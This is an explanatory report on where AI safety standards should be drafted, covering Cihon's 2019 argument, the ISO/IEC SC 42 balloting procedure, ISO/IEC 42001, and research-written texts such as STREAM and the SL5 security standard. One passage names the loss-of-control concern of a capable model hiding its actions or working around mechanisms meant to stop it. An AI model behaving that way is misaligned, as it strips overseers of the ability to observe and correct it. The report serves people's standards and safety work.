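# Where AI safety standards should be developed: formal standards bodies and research institutions

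## What a safety standard is and how the question of its host arose

AI safety standards are documents that set common rules for building, testing or managing AI systems so that the systems do less harm. Several kinds of organisation write them, or write drafts that others later turn into standards. The best known are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which have had a joint AI subcommittee, SC 42, since 2018. University centres, non-profits, government institutes and associations of AI companies also produce documents that developers treat as standards. In *Standards for AI Governance* (2019), a report for the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford, Peter Cihon asked which of these organisations should draft a safety standard, and at what stage. He thought SC 42 might eventually be a good host for safety standards,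 but that the earliest work might go better elsewhere.

### What counts as a standard

ISO and IEC define a standard strictly, as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". It gives "rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results", for "common and repeated use", to achieve "the optimum degree of order in a given context". Consensus here means that nobody keeps up serious opposition on an important point; it does not require unanimity. The definition comes from Guide 2, the general vocabulary that ISO/IEC (2004) published and confirmed as current in a review that ended in February 2026. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, reproduces the wording.

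A note under the definition adds that standards should rest on the "consolidated results of science, technology and experience". This is hard to satisfy for AI safety, because few results have been consolidated yet. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, describes the science of measuring AI safety as "still relatively immature" in *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*.

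Several other things resemble standards and are often called standards. A law binds because a public authority enacts it, whereas a standard is voluntary until somebody with power over a firm requires it. A statute and a standard could still contain the same testing rule. HZN's *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a glossary from the Croatian standards institute, groups regulations, standards, technical specifications and codes of practice under one heading, "normative document".

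A principle states an aim but not how to check whether it has been met. About 1,300 AI and robotics researchers had signed the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 by the time of Cihon's report. Under the principles, development teams should avoid corner-cutting on safety standards, but the document does not include those standards.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring method. GLUE, for example, combines nine tests of language understanding. A benchmark can become the measuring part of a standard, but it usually has no pass mark, and researchers adopt it because they find it useful, without a committee vote. A company policy is a text that a firm writes for itself and can change on its own. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies on the risks of their most capable models.

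Benchmarks, policies and best-practice guides can work as standards in practice even though no formal body has approved them. They can be called "standards-like documents", a class that includes most early writing on AI safety. AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance*, a British introduction to the field, uses "standard" only for documents published by recognised standards organisations.

### Products and processes, compatibility and harm

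Cihon sorts standards by what they govern and by why firms comply with them. A product standard sets the properties of a thing or the way to measure them, while a process standard sets what an organisation does when it makes or runs the thing. Firms want what Cihon calls "network standards" for compatibility, since a phone that reaches every other phone is worth more than one that reaches only its own model. "Enforced standards" limit harm to outsiders, and firms need pressure from a regulator, a large customer or the public to comply with them.

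His own examples from AI, all projects under way in January 2019, cover the four combinations. The IEEE in the table is a professional association for engineers that also publishes standards.

| | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| Firms want it for compatibility | SC 42's draft on AI concepts and terminology | IEEE P7003, methods to address algorithmic bias in development |
| It limits harm to others | IEEE P7009, fail-safe design of autonomous systems | IEEE P7005, certified handling of employee data |

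P7003 arguably belongs a row lower, because bias in a hiring tool hurts the applicants more than the firm that bought the tool.

Choosing a compatibility standard is a coordination game. Once most firms use a format, a firm that picks another one loses, so nobody has to police the choice. Preventing harm to others resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a precaution costs a firm *c*, saves the firm a loss of *b*, and saves everyone else a loss of *h*. If *b* < *c* < *b* + *h*, the precaution is worth its cost to society, but the firm will skip it. A certificate worth *r* to the firm, in reputation or access to customers, makes the precaution worthwhile for the firm once *b* + *r* > *c*.

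ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, shows that *r* can be large enough. Certification can cost more than $100,000 per facility, but by Cihon's count firms held over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, largely for the sake of their standing with environmental regulators. Cihon acknowledges that ISO 14001 spread decent practice among middling firms but did not solve the larger environmental problems.

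For AI research, *r* may be close to zero. No customer buys a training experiment, so none asks whether the laboratory ran it safely. Cihon concluded that a standard for safe conduct in basic research was "unlikely to develop without concerted effort from the AI community". Most of the later argument concerns this kind of standard, which is the hardest of the four to get.

### Four kinds of host

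In this report, a host is the organisation whose people and procedures produce a draft standard. Formal standards bodies such as ISO and IEC work through national members under set rules for reaching consensus, and governments widely recognise their standards. Universities and non-profits write frameworks and test methods as part of their research, and they answer to funders and peers. Government AI institutes test advanced models for a state. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offered to help establish best practice "that could later inform formal technical standards" and said it did not wish to mandate requirements. Company groups such as the Frontier Model Forum pool the developers' own practices.

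A more ambitious company group may follow. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the three developers' effort in September 2026. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the body would be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modeled on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

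These hosts overlap. The OECD's database of national AI policies lists contributions to SC 42 among the British institute's activities, so the same experts may write a test method in one body and argue for it in the other.

### Cihon's argument of 2019

Cihon wrote for AI researchers, most of whom had never dealt with a standards committee, and mainly urged them to start. He gave three reasons for preferring existing international bodies to something new.

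The first was expertise. These bodies generally require a technical reason for any proposed change to a draft, so a single well-informed researcher can have considerable influence. Cihon contrasted this with expert groups at the United Nations, which only advise, and with regulatory agencies, where experts have influence only if they join the staff and give up research. He weakened the point somewhat by cautioning that technical reasoning rarely singles out one correct text, and that the defensible versions favour different parties.

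He also valued the standards bodies' experience in bringing opponents to agreement, often through small changes to a draft. He expected this experience to help settle which AI research findings were mature enough to include in a standard. But he noted in a footnote that questions of safe procedure for advanced AI research had "not yet seen debate oriented towards consensus". A committee's skill at reconciling positions is much less useful where nobody has worked those positions out yet.

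The remaining reason was that ISO and IEC standards spread across borders through government purchasing, national regulation, multinational firms' demands on their suppliers and, for products, trade rules. Cihon rated SC 42 above the IEEE for this reason, although the IEEE's AI projects were further along at the time.

He then described two standards he thought worth having. The first was a process standard for safety. In its simplest form, it would be a checklist that researchers complete before starting a project, specifying precisely what the system should do, the measures taken to make it robust, and the methods for assuring that it behaves as intended. A more developed version would be a family of documents. One would define high-risk projects or sort projects into risk levels, another would set the precautions for each level, and others would govern certification and monitoring. In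 its most extensive form, Cihon imagined outside certifiers verifying compliance by monitoring in real time how researchers use large amounts of computing hardware.

The second was a uniform worldwide standard for measuring what AI systems can do. People applying the safety standard would use it to judge how dangerous a given system is, and it might support agreements between states, much as ISO's methods for counting greenhouse gas emissions support the Paris climate agreement. Benchmarks such as GLUE were a start, but each covered a narrow field, and Cihon warned that a measurement standard "cannot come ahead of fundamental research".

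Rough equivalents of both now exist. METR's first survey, in August 2024, found that every company policy it studied used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon. These are close to Cihon's risk levels, except that each company sets its own. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* sets out procedures for testing whether a model has such capabilities, and describes itself as a snapshot of practice in a fast-moving science. The companies and their association wrote these texts outside any formal standards body. This fits Cihon's guess about where early work would happen, though it cannot show that SC 42 would have done worse.

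Cihon makes this guess in a single sentence, writing that SC 42 "may one day offer a promising home" but that "initial proof-of-concept work may be done more effectively elsewhere". He hedges both claims and gives no separate argument for them. The passage is only about putting safety processes into effect on a large scale, which requires institutions that can enforce an agreement as well as reach one. He goes on to recommend work on "monitoring, incentives, and cooperation", and names OpenAI, the Center for the Governance of AI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge as places that were doing it. The proof-of-concept work therefore needed to test ways of securing compliance at least as much as the text of a checklist.

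The rest of the report contains reasons that Cihon could have given. In 2019, SC 42 had only a few preliminary projects, and its working group on trustworthiness was drafting three technical reports, on robustness, bias and trustworthiness in general. Of the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one. Researchers could also build benchmarks and software tools as part of their ordinary work, whereas sitting on a committee took extra time. Cihon still advised researchers to join SC 42's working groups at once, and he expected independent drafts to move into the formal system later, as several private file formats had.

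### What became of the hosts he named

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2019 Cihon listed it alongside two university centres. By September 2026, The Straits Times was describing it as one of the world's biggest AI companies, and it was helping to plan a self-regulatory standards body through which it would help write rules for its own conduct.

In 2019 the Center for the Governance of AI was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the institute's closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. The governance centre continued as an independent organisation, as The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global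 AI debate* notes.

"Research institution" describes a host at a particular date. OpenAI's interests changed while it kept its name and expertise. The Oxford institute sold no AI products but depended on a faculty that could close it. Government institutes change too. In early 2025 the British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name and took on a wider brief that included AI-enabled cyber threats. Standards need revision as the technology changes, so a host that closes or turns to other work leaves no one to maintain its documents. Cihon's advice therefore has to rest on the qualities that made those places suitable, rather than on the places themselves, and a host may gain one of those qualities while it loses another. OpenAI today surely knows more about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, than it did in 2019, and has far more to lose from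 a strict standard.

### Criteria for comparing hosts

Five qualities matter most. The most obvious is technical knowledge, which means that the drafters understand current systems and have tested them, rather than having to rely on what developers choose to tell them.

Whether standards are developed quickly depends on the comparison. United Nations University's *Using International Standards as an Agile Tool for Governance*, a post that Cihon wrote in July 2019, puts the normal time from the start of a standard to publication at no more than four years. He presented this as fast, since the OECD's privacy principles took nearly forty years to acquire real force. But four years is slow compared with the pace of AI. Cihon's example of a model that its developer had hesitated to publish in full was GPT-2, and four years after his post GPT-4 was on the market.

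Representation concerns which countries and firms have a say in the text, and whether the people who would bear the harm also have one. The formal bodies hold themselves to something like this. ISO/IEC Guide 59 (2019), their advice on good standards practice, lists openness, transparency, and impartiality and consensus among the principles of standards development. Independence concerns whether the host can write a rule that its own funders or members would dislike. It is separate from representation because a committee can seat every interested party and still favour those who can afford to send the most experts.

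The last criterion is the power to get a text adopted, through law, purchasing rules or the demands of customers. Cihon expected privately written standards to have trouble here, and lacking this power would be a serious problem for his two prototypes, since firms have little reason of their own to follow a costly safety rule. Its importance depends on the stage of the work. Three laboratories need nobody's authority to test whether a pre-training checklist catches anything, but a certificate meant to restrain a reluctant competitor is worth very little without that authority.

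## How the ISO/IEC committee on AI makes a standard

SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, belongs to JTC 1, the joint committee in which ISO and IEC write standards for information technology. SC 42 is one of 19 subcommittees that ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) listed for its plenary in São Paulo in May 2026. JTC 1 proposed the subcommittee in 2017, and delegates first met in Beijing in April 2018. SC 42's scope covers standardization "in the area of Artificial Intelligence" and advice to other ISO and IEC committees that deal with AI in their own fields, such as medical equipment or railways.

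### Officers, working groups and members

Each committee has a secretariat run by one national member. For SC 42 this is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), whose staff circulate drafts, collect comments and track deadlines. Wael William Diab, also from the United States, has chaired SC 42 since it began, and ISO lists his term as ending at the close of 2027. He will then have reached the nine-year limit for chairs set by the Directives, the common rulebook that ISO/IEC (2026) reissued this year. The chair has no vote and cannot represent his country as a delegate. But he decides when a draft has enough support to go to a ballot, which gives him considerable power in a system built on consensus.

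Working groups do most of the writing. SC 42 has five of its own, which cover foundational standards (such as terminology and management systems), data, trustworthiness, applications, and computational methods. In November 2024 their leaders came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 also has six joint working groups with other committees. The two that matter most for safety are the group on testing, shared with the software engineering committee, and the group on functional safety, shared with an IEC subcommittee on industrial control systems.

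The committee has grown quickly. In December 2020 ISO counted 31 participating and 16 observing members, 6 published documents and 22 in preparation. By September 2025 the committee had 49 participating and 26 observing members, 40 published documents and 61 active projects, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). More than 800 experts were taking part. ISO's page on the committee now lists 58 standards that serve the United Nations' development goals, though these may be counted differently. The whole committee meets twice a year. The hosts of the April 2026 meeting in Singapore expected more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts, according to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026).

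The committee's members are countries, each acting through its national body, such as ANSI or the British Standards Institution (BSI). Each country chooses whether to be a participating member, which must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings, or an observing member, which receives the documents and may comment and attend. A participating member gets a reminder, and can then be demoted to observer, if it misses one of the main ballots or if it both misses two meetings in a row and has no experts taking part in the work. Each country has one vote. If a country has separate members in ISO and IEC, one takes the lead and the country sends a single delegation.

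### How an individual gets in

Researchers cannot join SC 42 directly. They usually take part through a national mirror committee, a domestic group that follows SC 42's work and settles the country's position on each draft. The Directives make the national body responsible for taking account of all relevant domestic interests, but each country decides who sits on its committee.

The national body can then appoint the researcher as an expert in one of SC 42's working groups. Some outside organisations with liaison status can appoint experts too. Experts act in a personal capacity and may argue for a text that their country's mirror committee dislikes. A working group leader can invite someone who hasn't been appointed as a guest, but only for two meetings.

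Cihon's claim that one well-informed person can have considerable influence is most plausible in the working group, where experts decide by consensus without national votes. It is weaker at later stages, because national bodies vote on the draft and only the head of each delegation may vote at committee meetings. A researcher who persuades the working group may then have to persuade their own national body and rely on colleagues abroad to persuade theirs.

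People who only want to suggest a subject can also do so at the free workshops that SC 42 regularly holds with outside researchers and companies. Several of its projects began with ideas from these workshops.

### From proposal to publication

The procedure changed in October 2026. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) announced that one set of rules would replace the separate ISO, IEC and JTC 1 supplements on 5 October. SC 42 developed its existing standards under the JTC 1 supplement, whose procedures were somewhat different. The stages below follow the new edition.

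| Stage | Document | Who acts | What the draft needs in order to move on | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | Preliminary work item | An existing group studies the subject | A committee decision to register it; a proposal ballot to go further | 24 months |
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Participating members vote | Two-thirds in favour, and five members that supply experts | 12 weeks, or 8 |
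| Preparatory | Working draft | Working group experts write | Consensus in the group | No fixed period |
| Committee | Committee draft | All members of SC 42 comment | Consensus among participating members, as the chair judges it | 8 to 16 weeks for each draft |
| Enquiry | Draft international standard | All national bodies vote | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 12 weeks |
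| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote | The same two conditions | 6 weeks |
| Publication | International standard | The ISO and IEC offices publish | Correction of errors only | 6 weeks |

The preliminary stage is the most relevant to Cihon's guess about where early work should happen, because ISO and IEC provide it for technologies that are "not yet sufficiently mature" to go further. It gives the formal system a place for exploratory drafting. In April 2024, for example, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) registered a preliminary item on removing identities from machine-learning training data, backed an editor from India and asked for a call for experts. But the new rules make an item lapse after two years unless it has become a proposal, and the committee may not create a working group just for a preliminary item. The stage also doesn't come with a laboratory or a budget for experiments.

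A formal proposal can come from a national body, another committee, certain liaison organisations or the management of ISO and IEC. The proposer names a project leader, supplies a first draft or at least an outline, and explains how the work fits the committee's business plan. The proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, and in a committee with more than 16 participating members, at least five of those voting yes must commit experts. The second requirement may be harder to meet, because a country that wants a new safety standard has to find four others willing to assign experts to it.

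The working group then drafts a text until its members agree on it, and the secretariat sends it to the national bodies for comment. Most of the bargaining between countries should happen in this committee stage. SC 42 must answer every comment it receives. If the objections are serious, the group revises the text and sends it out again, repeating this until it reaches agreement or gives up.

There is normally no vote at this point, and the chair judges whether there is consensus in consultation with the committee manager. This takes more discretion than the word "consensus" suggests. The committee's leaders decide which interests are concerned, whether an objector speaks for an important part of them, and whether the objection has been kept up in recorded meetings. If an objection meets these tests, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they do not have to succeed. Under the Directives,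 sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". A defeated party can appeal, and two participating members can force a meeting if they disagree with the plan to move a draft forward. If the chair is in doubt about consensus, a two-thirds vote may settle the matter. The chair can also skip this stage when the experts already agree, which previously took a committee decision.

At the enquiry stage every national body in ISO and IEC may vote, whatever its status in SC 42. A country that will accept the draft only if a clause is changed has to vote no and give technical reasons. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but the comments call for technical changes, the chair can send out the revised text as a final draft or put it through another enquiry ballot, lasting eight weeks. Nobody can change the technical content of a final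 draft, so the last ballot is a choice between accepting and rejecting it.

The fixed voting and comment periods add up to 38 weeks if each happens once (12 + 8 + 12 + 6), so most of the development time goes into writing, answering comments and preparing texts between ballots.

Until this month, a committee chose a timetable of 18, 24 or 36 months for each project. A February 2026 list from ISO (2026) still marks new proposals as "SDT 24" and "SDT 36", short for standards development track. The new rules replace the tracks with a single limit. A project must reach the approval stage within 36 months, and an international standard can get one extension of up to 12 months. The ISO and IEC offices cancel a project that misses the limit, or that has not reached the enquiry stage six months before it. The time limit is paused during testing across laboratories. This could be valuable for AI evaluation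 methods, since a committee can wait while several laboratories check whether the same test gives them the same result.

From May 2027, each published document will carry a stability date, the year until which the committee expects to leave it unchanged. For a first edition, this can be at most five years after publication. Before that date, the committee must confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the document, and a confirmation can last up to 12 years. The committee can also start a revision early, and will surely need to for most documents on fast-moving AI methods.

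### Counting a ballot

Suppose 30 participating members vote on a draft international standard, 21 for and 9 against, and no other country votes. The draft meets the two-thirds requirement with 70% support, but it fails because more than a quarter of the votes (30%) are negative.

The general rule is easy to write down. Let participating members cast *a* votes for and *b* against, and let all other national bodies cast *c* for and *d* against. The draft passes when

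*a* ≥ 2*b*  and  *a* + *c* ≥ 3(*b* + *d*).

If only participating members vote, then *c* and *d* are zero and the draft needs three-quarters of the votes, so the familiar figure of two-thirds is somewhat misleading. If all 49 of SC 42's participating members voted and nobody else did, it would take 13 negative votes to stop a draft.

Observers and countries outside the committee can change the result, because their votes count towards the limit on negative votes but not towards the two-thirds majority. In the 21–9 example, six extra votes in favour would make the opposition 9 out of 36, exactly a quarter, and the draft would pass. Five observers could also defeat a text that participating members support by 25 to 5 if they voted against it and no one else voted, since 10 of the 35 votes would be negative.

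Abstentions don't count in either calculation. If two of the nine opponents abstain, the vote becomes 21–7, the negative share falls to a quarter, and the draft passes. A negative vote without technical comments is not counted either. ISO and IEC encourage a country to abstain when it has no expert input or no agreement at home. The advice is sensible, but a country that abstains because nobody can put its vague worries about a safety text in technical terms makes the text easier to pass than a counted no vote would.

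SC 42 does much of its safety work in joint working groups, which complicate the count. According to the Japanese Standards Association (JSA), ISO's technical management board clarified in 2026 that only participating members of the lead committee count towards the two-thirds threshold. When an ISO committee and an IEC committee share the work, each organisation holds its own ballot.

### Documents that need less agreement

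An international standard is the most demanding type of document that SC 42 can publish. Three less demanding types skip the enquiry ballot and go to a single eight-week vote on publication.

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Votes needed to publish | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| International standard | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes, and no more than a quarter of all votes negative | Settled subjects |
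| Technical specification | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes | Subjects still under development |
| Publicly available specification | Yes | A simple majority of participating members' votes | Urgent market need |
| Technical report | No | A simple majority of participating members' votes | Background and surveys |

A 21–9 vote defeats an international standard but is enough to publish a technical specification. When a draft standard fails, ISO and IEC let SC 42 turn it into a draft specification and vote on that without starting again. Competing specifications may coexist if none conflicts with an international standard. A technical specification seems to suit AI safety better than a full standard, because firms can follow definite requirements while experts still disagree about the method. A publicly available specification is even easier to approve but lasts at most six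 years.

Unlike a standard, a technical report cannot contain requirements or even recommendations, so a firm can learn from it but has nothing to comply with. All three documents that SC 42's trustworthiness group was drafting in 2019 were technical reports, which means nobody could have certified a laboratory against them.

### ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard

SC 42's best-known standard began at the Tokyo meeting of October 2019, where the committee set up an advisory group on AI management systems. In April 2020 the committee approved a justification study, an extra step that ISO and IEC require before anyone writes a new management system standard. In October it approved the project plan and gave the work to the foundational working group. Two years later it marked the project as horizontal, meaning committees in many fields could build on it. ISO and IEC published the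 standard in December 2023, about 38 months after the project plan was approved and 50 months after the Tokyo meeting.

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems. It governs how they manage this work, not the properties of the systems themselves, much as ISO 14001 governs environmental management. Top management must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must set criteria for acceptable risk, assess its AI risks against those criteria, decide how to treat the risks and keep records. It must also assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. An annex lists 38 controls, on matters such as data, documentation, suppliers and the system's life cycle, and the organisation must justify leaving any out. It must also carry out internal audits and management reviews, and correct the failures they uncover.

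An outside body can certify that an organisation's AI management system meets ISO/IEC 42001, but SC 42 published supporting documents only after the standard itself. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify these systems, came out between October 2024 and September 2025, so the first certifiers worked without it. ISO/IEC 42005, on impact assessment, came out in the same period, more than two years after SC 42 agreed in April 2022 to put it to a proposal ballot. The committee has since started work on guidance for implementing 42001.

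For frontier AI, the gap in ISO/IEC 42001 is that each developer sets its own risk criteria. The standard does not specify which dangerous capabilities a developer must test for, what score a model must stay under or at what level of risk training must stop. One laboratory might treat any substantial help with biological weapons as a reason to withhold a model, while another with an equally capable model might decide that a filter on its answers is enough. Both could be certified if each had assessed the risk, recorded its decision and followed its own procedure. An auditor could criticise a careless assessment, but would have no common threshold for judging a careful but permissive one.

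ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore only part of the process standard that Cihon described. It includes the certification and continuing checks, but not the shared risk levels. In principle, a developer could include its own policy on capability thresholds in a 42001 management system, and an auditor could then check whether the developer followed it.

### What SC 42 has written on safety

The committee has produced a fair amount on safety in the ordinary engineering sense. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, gives guidance on managing AI risk. Like 42001, it helps an organisation structure its decisions but leaves the organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable. Another series covers the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep performing when their inputs or conditions change. One part covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof, and in April 2023 the committee agreed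 to hold a ballot on another part about statistical methods. SC 42 has also published documents on reducing unwanted bias and explaining AI systems' outputs.

Its work on functional safety is more specific. Functional safety concerns equipment whose safety depends on a control system working correctly, such as a press that stops when a hand enters it. In April 2020 SC 42 approved a technical report, TR 5469, on three situations: AI inside the safety function itself, conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI system controls, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Since a report cannot set requirements, the committee followed it with a series of technical specifications, TS 22440. In the 2025 plan, the joint group intended to ballot these within a year, publish them within three, and perhaps convert them into an international standard later. Getting from an approved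 report to a full standard would thus take most of a decade, though the specifications would provide usable requirements sooner.

The joint group with the software engineers handles testing and is writing a series numbered ISO/IEC 42119. In its 2025 road map, the group planned an introduction and a part on testing machine-learning systems within three years, and a part on systems that keep learning after release, numbered 42119-8, in five years or more. By April 2026 Singapore had proposed a different 42119-8, on testing generative AI, according to EnterpriseSG, so a country can apparently change the road map by bringing a draft.

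New areas in the 2025 plan include guidance for generative AI applications, ways to address their risks, and the quality of their output data. The plan also lists projects on reporting AI incidents, assessing the resilience of AI systems, and teaming humans with machines. One priority of SC 42's data group for the following 12 months was managing the context information that AI agents use.

None of the publications and new areas that SC 42 lists in the plan is about catastrophic risk or loss of control. The closest is a "potential AGI related topic" (AGI is artificial general intelligence), which the computational working group's road map places five or more years away. The entry is a placeholder with no scope or title.

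Some of SC 42's documents have titles that sound relevant to loss of control. In April 2021 the committee agreed to ballot a proposal on the controllability of automated AI systems, which led to the technical specification TS 8200 in 2024. TS 8200 covers how an operator observes a system's state, changes that state and takes over control. In April 2023 the committee agreed to a ballot on guidance for human oversight. Both subjects matter to a developer worried about losing control of an advanced model. But an engineer who hands control of a vehicle or machine back to a person can usually rely on the system's reports of its own state. Loss-of-control researchers worry about a harder case, in which a capable model hides what it is doing or works around the mechanism meant to stop it.

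SC 42's scope does not rule out a standard for that case, and a firm could already include the case in a risk assessment using the committee's general guidance. The obstacle is starting a project. Someone would have to submit a draft specific enough for national bodies to judge, and five participating members would have to provide people who can work on it.

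## How universities and non-profits write early standards

Researchers at a university or a non-profit can start work on a standard as soon as a few of them have time and money. They don't need the ballot or the commitments from five countries that SC 42 requires, and they publish when they think the text is good enough.

Four documents written this way cover different parts of the safety of large AI models. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), written at UC Berkeley, adapts general rules for managing AI risk to models that many products depend on. It builds on a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and on SC 42's ISO/IEC 23894. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), written for the AI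 Standards Lab, a research group, catalogues the ways such models can cause harm and the measures against them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets requirements for protecting frontier models from the most capable state hackers.

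| Document | Authors | Version | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley profile | Eight | 1.0 in 2023, 1.1 in January 2025 | Recommended steps, nine of them a minimum |
| AI Standards Lab catalogue | Six | October 2024 | Descriptions of risks and measures, without instructions |
| STREAM | Eight | 1, in August 2025 | 28 criteria for a published report |
| SL5 standard | Six, with a technical group of about 100 | 0.1, in March 2026 | Security controls for buildings, networks, hardware and staff |

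### From a checklist to a numbered version

STREAM grew out of a checklist that Luca Righetti, one of its authors, wrote in 2024 for analysing developers' reports on weapons-related tests. Righetti works at the Center for the Governance of AI, which published Cihon's report. The three lead authors separately extended his checklist, drawing on faults they had noticed in recent model reports, in which developers describe a new model's safety tests. They then compared and merged their drafts.

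Developers sometimes change published tests, as OpenAI did when it turned a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols into open-ended questions for its o3 model. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such a change can improve a test, but outsiders cannot compare the new score with older ones unless the developer explains what it changed.

The authors sent the merged draft to 23 outside experts and revised it. They also asked five people to grade two recent model reports using a near-final version, to check that different readers would reach similar grades, and clarified the text in response. Version 1 came out in August 2025. About two months later, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three more reports against STREAM, partly to learn which recommendations developers would find hard to follow, which can inform later versions.

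The Berkeley team also tested a draft of its guidance on existing models and published the results separately from the profile. Such trials seem to be uncommon. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues reviewed the resources for evaluating AI before building their own framework at Carnegie Mellon University, and concluded in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) that few offer evidence that they are usable or effective in practice.

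The SL5 standard followed a longer period of research. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, studied how a developer could prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. RAND published an interim report in 2023 and the final one, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. The final report defines five security levels. A developer at the highest level, SL5, could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers.

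The SL5 Task Force, a group separate from RAND, wrote the detailed standard for that level. It began work in March 2025. In a talk that May, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) described it as a cross-industry group of around 40 people. By March 2026, its technical side alone had about 100 people, including security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators. The task force published version 0.1 of the standard a year after it started, following nine months of workshops and research.

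Thiergart and colleagues call their text a preliminary draft and expect significant changes. Its nearest equivalent in SC 42 is a working draft, so it can't be fairly compared with ISO/IEC 42001, which took SC 42 50 months. How quickly a host can update a finished text is a better measure of the difference in speed. NIST released a profile on generative AI in July 2024, and the Berkeley team had incorporated actions from it by January 2025.

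### Who decides

In all four cases the authors decided what went in. STREAM's 23 reviewers came from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies, and the authors chose them for their experience with AI transparency, designing such tests or weapons risks. None of the reviewers had a vote. Under SC 42's rule for an international standard, opposition from six of them, just over a quarter, could have stopped the text.

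The pool of suitable reviewers is small. RAND circulated *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal for a European group on evaluation standards, to collect informal comments before formal peer review. Those thanked for comments include Anthony Barrett, lead author of the Berkeley profile, and Koen Holtman, who co-wrote the AI Standards Lab's catalogue. Such reviewers can spot technical mistakes quickly, but they may share assumptions that a delegation from outside the field would question.

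AI companies cannot veto a text written this way, but they still influence it because a voluntary reporting standard achieves nothing if developers ignore it. McCaslin and colleagues tried not to add significantly to the work of company safety teams, and they adapted or removed criteria that people familiar with the tests flagged as sensitive. This is reasonable for a first version. But informal comments, unlike a ballot, leave no record of who opposed what, so an outsider can hardly tell how much the companies weakened the text or whether they improved it.

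The SL5 Task Force gave the companies a larger role. Decision-makers from AI laboratories joined national security officials, chip suppliers and others on an executive track that set strategic direction. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief of information security and Anthropic's deputy chief among the contributors, but caution that being listed does not imply endorsement. In SC 42, the same two people would normally have to participate through a national body, and their employers would have no formal say over the committee's direction.

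Gipiškis and colleagues left the contested decisions to others. Their catalogue explains what each measure is but never when a developer must use it. They think the hardest step in safety engineering is judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because this takes moral as well as technical judgement. They argue that under the EU AI Act, a developer's safety engineers and managers should find out what society as a whole accepts rather than make the moral judgement alone. A team of six researchers can describe a risk well but has no authority to decide whether it is acceptable.

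### What the documents ask for

STREAM's criteria are detailed enough for an outsider to check. One covers how to interpret a test score. At a minimum, the developer must state whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous capability. For full credit, it must give the score ranges that would count as such evidence, justify them briefly and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test.

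McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model cannot solve laboratory problems as well as an expert. A higher score would mean more testing is needed. If the model then scores 70%, the developer cannot raise the threshold to 75% without others noticing.

The criterion does not assess whether 60% was a sensible threshold. STREAM grades only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a badly designed test, describe it fully and still get full marks. STREAM acknowledges this and warns against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A good grade means that other experts have enough information to find the test's flaws.

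The SL5 standard would change how a laboratory is built. The network for developing and training protected models must have no connection to outside networks. Within it, the systems that handle weights directly must sit in enclaves, each in a single facility, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. If the weights fill *W* bits and at most *r* bits can leave per second, a thief who had beaten every other control would still need at least *W*/*r* seconds to copy them. With illustrative figures of one terabyte of weights and a limit of one megabit per second, this is 8 × 10¹² / 10⁶ = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

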